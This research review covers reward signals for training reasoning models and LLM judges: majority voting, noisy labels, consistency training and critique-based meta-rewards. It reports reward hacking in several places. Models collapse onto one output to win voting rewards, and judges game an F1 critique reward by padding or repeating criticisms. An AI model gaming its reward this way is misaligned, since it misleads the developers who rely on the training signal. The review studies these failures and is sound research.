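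The number of critiques had a clearer effect. With Qwen2.5-1.5B and the unanimity rule, the general reasoning average rose from 33.2 with two critiques to 34.1 with four and 35.0 with eight, and mathematics scores rose too. The team attributes these gains to a more accurate consensus. But under the unanimity rule, extra critiques also reduce the number of penalties. If each critique has an independent 70% chance of catching an error, two critiques penalise it 49% of the time and eight penalise it 6% of the time. Repeating the experiment with a majority vote would show whether the gains came from better accuracy or from fewer penalties.

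The team also added the large model's verdict on the whole solution to the final-answer reward. With this combined reward, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.1, no better than with the final-answer reward alone. A verdict adds little when the reward already includes a check against the known answer, so this result doesn't show that step votes are better than verdict votes.

The method uses known answers in a second way, because the critic sees a correct solution. When Xie and colleagues removed that solution, the mathematics average fell from 33.1 to 32.4 and the general reasoning average rose from 42.9 to 43.5, so the critic may not need it much. But the term r still depended on the known answer, so this didn't test training without ground truth.

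### Why voting among solutions collapsed

When Rahman and colleagues used a vote among the 16 attempts as the reward, accuracy was at first similar to that of RLVR but collapsed after about 150 training steps. By then the model had learned to give identical wrong answers.

Suppose eight of 16 attempts at Tim's problem end in 42, five in the correct 34 and three in other numbers. The vote rewards 42 and penalises 34, so next time perhaps ten attempts end in 42. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

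A model can also get the maximum reward by always giving the same answer, without reading the problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Its scores improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Among the models they first tested, only those with extra mathematical pretraining improved under majority voting. A Llama model that had failed did improve after further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning.

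The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several safeguards, including TTRL-Guard and CoVo. TTRL-Guard monitors the vote for correct answers disappearing and intervenes before wrong answers dominate. CoVo also factors in how consistently the intermediate steps support the answer. Both still derive their reward from the model's own answers.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that voting works for making training data but is unstable as a direct reward. Their experiment supports this only for votes among solutions, where the model being trained is also the voter and can change the result by changing its answers. Xie and colleagues' critics are separate models that don't change during training. Their votes served as a direct reward without a reported collapse, although the known answers also helped keep training stable.

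### Which labelling errors do lasting harm?

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the early success of voting among solutions, even though wrong majorities can reinforce themselves. Each update combines the attempts at hundreds of problems, and a problem's own attempts account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless the errors on many problems push the model in the same direction.

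The team measured this with the cosine between the expected update under a given reward and the expected update under known answers. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and a negative one means that the model moves away from the right direction. For Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Known answers, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
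| Known answers, 20% flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Known answers, 30% flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| An existing reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Response length | – | −0.415 |

The estimated cosine of 1.011 exceeds 1 only because of sampling error. Random errors left the direction intact, but the same number of errors tied to length nearly destroyed it. In another model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

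Rahman, Shen and colleagues found a similar tolerance in full training runs. They replaced the known answer to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% of the answers made little difference in most settings, and Qwen models trained on mathematics or science kept their gains even at 70%. Llama models deteriorated when 50% or more were replaced.

The early success doesn't last, though. After 20 updates in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the model's majority answer was right on 77.2% of MATH-500 problems when the reward came from voting and 84.5% when it came from known answers, up from 74.7% before training. The errors in successive updates were slightly aligned, so they accumulated faster than they would by chance. The runs were far too short to reach the point where Rahman and colleagues saw a collapse.

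Voting among verifications removes random mistakes, which do fairly little harm in training, but leaves the shared mistakes that do lasting harm. The better labels may therefore improve the final model less than their accuracy suggests. Appending a solved problem is an extreme case of a shared weakness, since the same trick works on every problem.

Removing random errors still has some value. Wilson and colleagues prove that flipping each reward with probability ε shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2ε of its full size. In Rahman and colleagues' hand-checked sample, 24% of step labels were wrong with a single verification and 11% with step consistency. If verdicts had the same error rates and all the errors were random, the update would be 52% of its full size with a single verification and 78% with step consistency. A higher learning rate could make up much of that difference, but it would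 also amplify the shared errors.

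## What replaces the step vote when an answer has no steps?

Developers can still take a vote on which of two answers is better, but the vote doesn't check the judge's reasons. The most promising check compares those reasons with points raised in human critiques. Developers can instead reward the judge for giving similar reasons every time. This needs no human critiques and makes the judge's verdicts more consistent, but it can also reinforce a mistake that most of its samples share.

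Answers to open-ended requests, such as explaining a historical event or comforting a friend, have no steps to vote on. A generative reward model takes the request and two answers, writes a critique and selects one answer as better. One critique may discuss accuracy and another tone, so the critiques have no matching step labels to count.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what caused the French Revolution. Answer A lists economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and debts from the American Revolution. Answer B mainly blames the weakness of Louis XVI. A human reviewer preferred A because B was inaccurate. The judge also chose A, but wrote that both answers were factually correct and that A was better structured. A reward based on the verdict alone would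 give this judgement full reward, even though the judge missed the inaccuracy in B.

With only two options, guessing works half the time. Suppose a judge finds sound reasons in a share s of cases and then always chooses correctly. In the other cases it guesses, with probability g of being right. The share of its right verdicts that lack sound reasons is

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

For s = 60% and g = 50%, this is 25%. For a mathematics problem where a guess succeeds 1% of the time, it is 0.7%.

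The measured rates for open-ended answers are similar to the first figure or higher. Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those of a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. Some of these critiques may still be sound, because the team counted a critique as flawed if it missed the human reviewer's main points.

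Wang and colleagues found very few such mismatches in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with ProcessBench, where experts found errors in many solutions with correct final answers. Those solutions came from older models, but the team had Gemini compare solutions with a reference, so their rate for mathematics may be too low.

### Choosing which judgements to count

DeepSeek-GRM, which DeepSeek described in April 2025, combines several sampled judgements by voting. For each request, the model writes its own principles for judging, then a critique, then a score for each answer. A plain vote adds up the scores from all the judgements. In a guided vote, a second model, the meta reward model, first rates the judgements, and only the scores from the highest-rated ones are added.

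Suppose eight judgements of the French Revolution answers give these scores out of 10:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Three judgements that notice B's error | 8 each | 4 each |
| Five judgements that miss it | 5 each | 8 each |
| Plain vote, all eight | 49 | 52 |
| Guided vote, the first three and one other | 29 | 20 |

The plain vote chooses B and the guided vote chooses A. Both use eight judgements, so the guided vote adds only eight ratings. DeepSeek reports that additional samples also improve accuracy more with the guided vote.

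The benefit depends on the quality of the ratings. If they contain no information, keeping four judgements out of eight just halves the number of votes. If all eight judgements miss B's error, as can easily happen when samples make the same mistakes, the meta reward model has no better judgement to select.

### Training a judge on its own agreement

Instead of combining verdicts when the judge is in use, a developer can train the judge on them. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, have a judge assess each pair of answers eight times at every training step, then make a label from the verdicts:

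1. Count +1 for each verdict that prefers the second answer and −1 for each that prefers the first, and take the average.
2. Average the labels that the same pair received earlier in training.
3. Add the two averages. A positive sum makes the second answer the winner, and a negative sum the first. If the sum is zero, the pair earns no reward.
4. Give each judgement +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

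For example, if three of eight verdicts prefer the second answer, the current average is −0.25. If the earlier labels were +1, +1, −1 and +1, their average is 0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the label favours the second answer even though most current verdicts prefer the first. The history makes it harder for a judge to change its own labels by drifting towards one answer, the kind of feedback that ruined Rahman and colleagues' vote among solutions. Removing the history also hurt performance most, lowering the 8-billion-parameter judge's average on five benchmarks from 73.5 to 70.4. Removing the current vote lowered it to 72.3.

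The share of generated labels that agreed with human labels rose from 80% at the start to 91.5% after 320 steps, so the judge was not simply converging on arbitrary answers. Using human labels to remove the wrongly labelled pairs barely changed the average, which went from 73.5 to 73.3.

The method still needs some human labels. Before training, Liang and colleagues removed the pairs that the judge got right in all eight attempts, and they needed the human preferences to identify them. A developer without labels could drop every pair on which the judge gave the same answer all eight times, but that would also remove the pairs it got wrong every time.

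The second part of the reward depends on the written critiques:

1. An embedding model turns each critique into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Software computes the cosine similarity of every two vectors, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
3. It ranks the eight critiques by their similarity to the others.
4. The top-ranked critiques earn a bonus of 0.1, provided that their verdicts match the label.

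### Are similar critiques reliable?

The bonus is based on the assumption that similar critiques are more trustworthy, but a shared bias would also make critiques similar. Suppose all eight judgements of the French Revolution answers choose A, but six praise its structure and only two mention B's error. If the most similar half receives the bonus, four critiques about structure get a reward of 1.1, and the other four, including both that found the error, get 1.0.

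Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter, because Liang and colleagues train with GRPO, which magnifies small differences when the rewards are otherwise equal. The four favoured critiques get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Training would then discourage the two best critiques as strongly as if they had reached the wrong verdict.

Liang and colleagues tested the assumption by giving the bonus to the least similar critiques instead. For their 4-billion-parameter judge, the results were:

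| Critiques that earn the bonus | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 52.0 |
| Most similar | 80.3 | 56.1 |
| Least similar | 81.2 | 50.6 |

The team concludes that similar critiques support more reliable judgements, but the whole advantage comes from JudgeBench, where a judge gets credit only if it chooses the right answer in both presentation orders. A judge that is right 75% of the time in each order scores 56% if its errors in the two orders are independent, and 75% if it makes the same errors both times. It can therefore gain 19 points without being right more often in either order. On RewardBench, where each pair is shown in only one order, rewarding similarity gave the lowest score of the three.

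Scoring RewardBench in both orders supports this reading. Scored that way, the judge trained on agreement got 74.2 and one trained on human preference labels got 71.4. Under the ordinary rule, they got 80.3 and 80.0. Consistency is still useful, because a reward that changes with the order of the answers adds noise to training, but consistency doesn't show that the reasons are right.

The larger judge's results fit the assumption better. With this 8-billion-parameter judge, the similarity bonus raised all five benchmark scores by 0.7 to 2.9 points, so it may have improved accuracy as well.

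An example from the paper shows that a critique's wording can reveal little about its quality. A user asks whether "the NHI", meaning national health insurance, is top-down or bottom-up. One answer explains both approaches in general terms. The other calls Taiwan's system bottom-up because the population pays premiums, although it also describes the government setting payment rates. Before training, the judge described the first answer as accurate but general and the second as accurate and specific, and it preferred the second. After training, it preferred the first, as the human reviewers had, but it described both answers in almost the same way as before and still called the second accurate.

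A similarity bonus could also favour more superficial critiques, because stock phrases make critiques resemble each other. Wang and colleagues trained a judge only on verdicts, and its critiques used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs and relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". A judge trained with human critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs.

### Comparing critiques with human ones

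Wang and colleagues measure similarity to a human critique instead of similarity among the judge's own critiques. They first checked whether a language model could assess critiques without such help. They labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect by hand, then counted how often each model agreed with them:

| Model | Reading the critique alone | Comparing its main points with a human critique |
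|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

The sample is small, but the human critique helped every model. Without it, GPT-4o mini did worse than a coin flip. Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier for proofs had a similar advantage because it could read an expert's notes.

For training, GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from the judge's critique and the human's critique. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same answer. Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that match, recall is the share of the human's arguments that the judge found, and the similarity score is the F1 of the two. If the human found a fatal error, it is the only one of the human's arguments that counts.

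In the French Revolution example, if B's inaccuracy counts as a fatal error, the critique about structure scores 0. A critique that names the error and one other point has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67. One that names the error and four other points has the same recall but a precision of 1/5, so it scores 0.33. A score above 0.5 adds a bonus to the reward of 1 for the right verdict. The reward for a wrong verdict is 0, regardless of the critique.

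Judges learned to exploit this reward too. When the team used recall alone, the judge listed far too many criticisms to match the human's. With F1, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism. The team then instructed GPT-5 mini to give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

### Extending human critiques to other data

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the main training set had a human critique. For the rest, Wang and colleagues use MetaRM, a copy of the judge with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a number. MetaRM takes the request, both answers and the judge's critique as input, and is trained to predict the reward that comparing the judge's critique with a human one would have given. This prediction is used as a training reward, whereas DeepSeek's meta reward model is used to select votes.

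The offline version learns once, before the judge's training begins. The online version also learns from the judge's latest critiques at every step, using the pairs with human critiques, and then scores the remaining pairs. To compare them, the team used human critiques for half of a dataset called HelpSteer3 and tried different rewards for the other half. These are averages over seven benchmarks for two judges:

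| Reward for the half without human critiques | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only (naive mixing) | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Verdict and offline MetaRM | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Verdict and online MetaRM | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Online MetaRM without the verdict | 55.8 | 61.4 |

The online MetaRM did better because the judge's critiques change during training. The offline MetaRM gradually became less accurate as the critiques grew less like those it had learned from. But updating MetaRM too aggressively lowered the Qwen judge's average to 54.1.

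Naive mixing did worse than using verdict-only rewards on both halves. The team calls the result "catastrophic" and attributes it to conflicting reward signals. That explanation seems incomplete, because GRPO compares a judgement only with other judgements of the same pair, so a bonus on one half of the data doesn't lower the relative score of judgements on the other half. With half the human critiques, one would expect a smaller benefit rather than a loss.

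On the full training set, the paper reports an average of 64.8 for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 61.6 for a version without the critique reward. The 64.8 covers only six of the seven benchmarks. Over all seven, the average is 63.4, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. In comparisons of open-ended answers, a model trained with the critique-rewarded judge won 52% of the time, against 39% for a model trained with the verdict-only judge.

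### Checking critiques against key points

A single similarity score doesn't tell the judge which point it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep that information by using a meta-critic with two parts. One part reads the request and both answers and writes up to five key points that a good critique should cover. The other compares the judge's critique with each point and labels the point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique scores

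q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The human critique of the French Revolution answers makes two key points, that A is accurate and that B is not. The judge rated both as accurate, so it matched one point and got the other wrong, for a score of 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. If it had left out B's accuracy, the score would have been 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. As in Wang and colleagues' method, the score adds to the reward only when the verdict is right.

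The meta-critic first learns from 12,000 answer pairs with human critiques, from which another language model extracted the key points. A further 48,000 pairs have only a label for the preferred answer. On those, the meta-critic gets a higher reward when its key points lead to higher scores for critiques with the right verdict than for critiques with the wrong one.

The key points also help when all eight judgements of a pair are wrong, a case from which GRPO normally learns nothing. Li and colleagues have the judge revise one of the critiques after reading the key points and their labels, but without being told which answer is preferred. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the original, so GRPO has a correct judgement to learn from.

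The team trained two judges on the same 60,000 pairs with several methods and averaged the results over seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Similarity to human critiques, with MetaRM | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| Key points | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, Wang and colleagues' method hardly improved on verdict-only training. Li and colleagues may not have tuned that method as carefully as their own, and they used a third as many human critiques as Wang and colleagues did. Even so, the same human critiques helped much more when used as key points than when used to compute a similarity score.

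Removing parts of the method from the Gemma judge shows where the gain came from. The last column gives the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques, as GPT-5.5 assessed them against human ones:

| Version | Benchmark average | Unreliable critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3 | 17.1% |
| No revision of failed critiques | 69.3 | 19.9% |
| No reward for matching key points | 68.2 | 25.8% |
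| Key points only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4 | 22.1% |
| Key-point writer fixed after its initial training | 66.7 | 23.0% |

The fourth row, a form of naive mixing, did about as well as verdict-only training, which suggests that the harm Wang and colleagues saw is not inevitable. Keeping the key-point writer fixed was worse than having no meta-critic. The offline MetaRM had a milder form of the same problem.

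The percentages are more useful for comparing versions of the method than as absolute error rates, because the two agreement measures evidently count matches very differently. For the full method, 83% of critiques with correct verdicts scored above 0.5 for agreement with the human critique, but the average on the other measure was only 19%.

### Agreement compared with human judgement

For verdicts, agreement can be a good substitute for human labels. Without JudgeBench, where consistency has a large effect, Liang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 74.7, compared with 74.5 for one trained on human preferences. With 8 billion parameters, the averages were 77.7 and 76.8.

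The evidence favours checking a judge's reasons against an outside source. Li and colleagues' key-point reward cut the share of unreliable critiques by a third. Liang and colleagues measured verdicts, consistency and length, but not whether the critiques were correct. A human critique can also introduce a point that all eight of the judge's samples missed, which agreement among those samples cannot do.

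Outside checking also has weaknesses. For most of the training data, the "human" key points are a model's predictions of what a person would have said. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't rule out reward hacking, and that a revised critique with the right verdict may not contain better evidence. Wang and colleagues add that reviewers from one population may not share another's preferences, so a judge that closely matches their critiques could still judge badly for other users.
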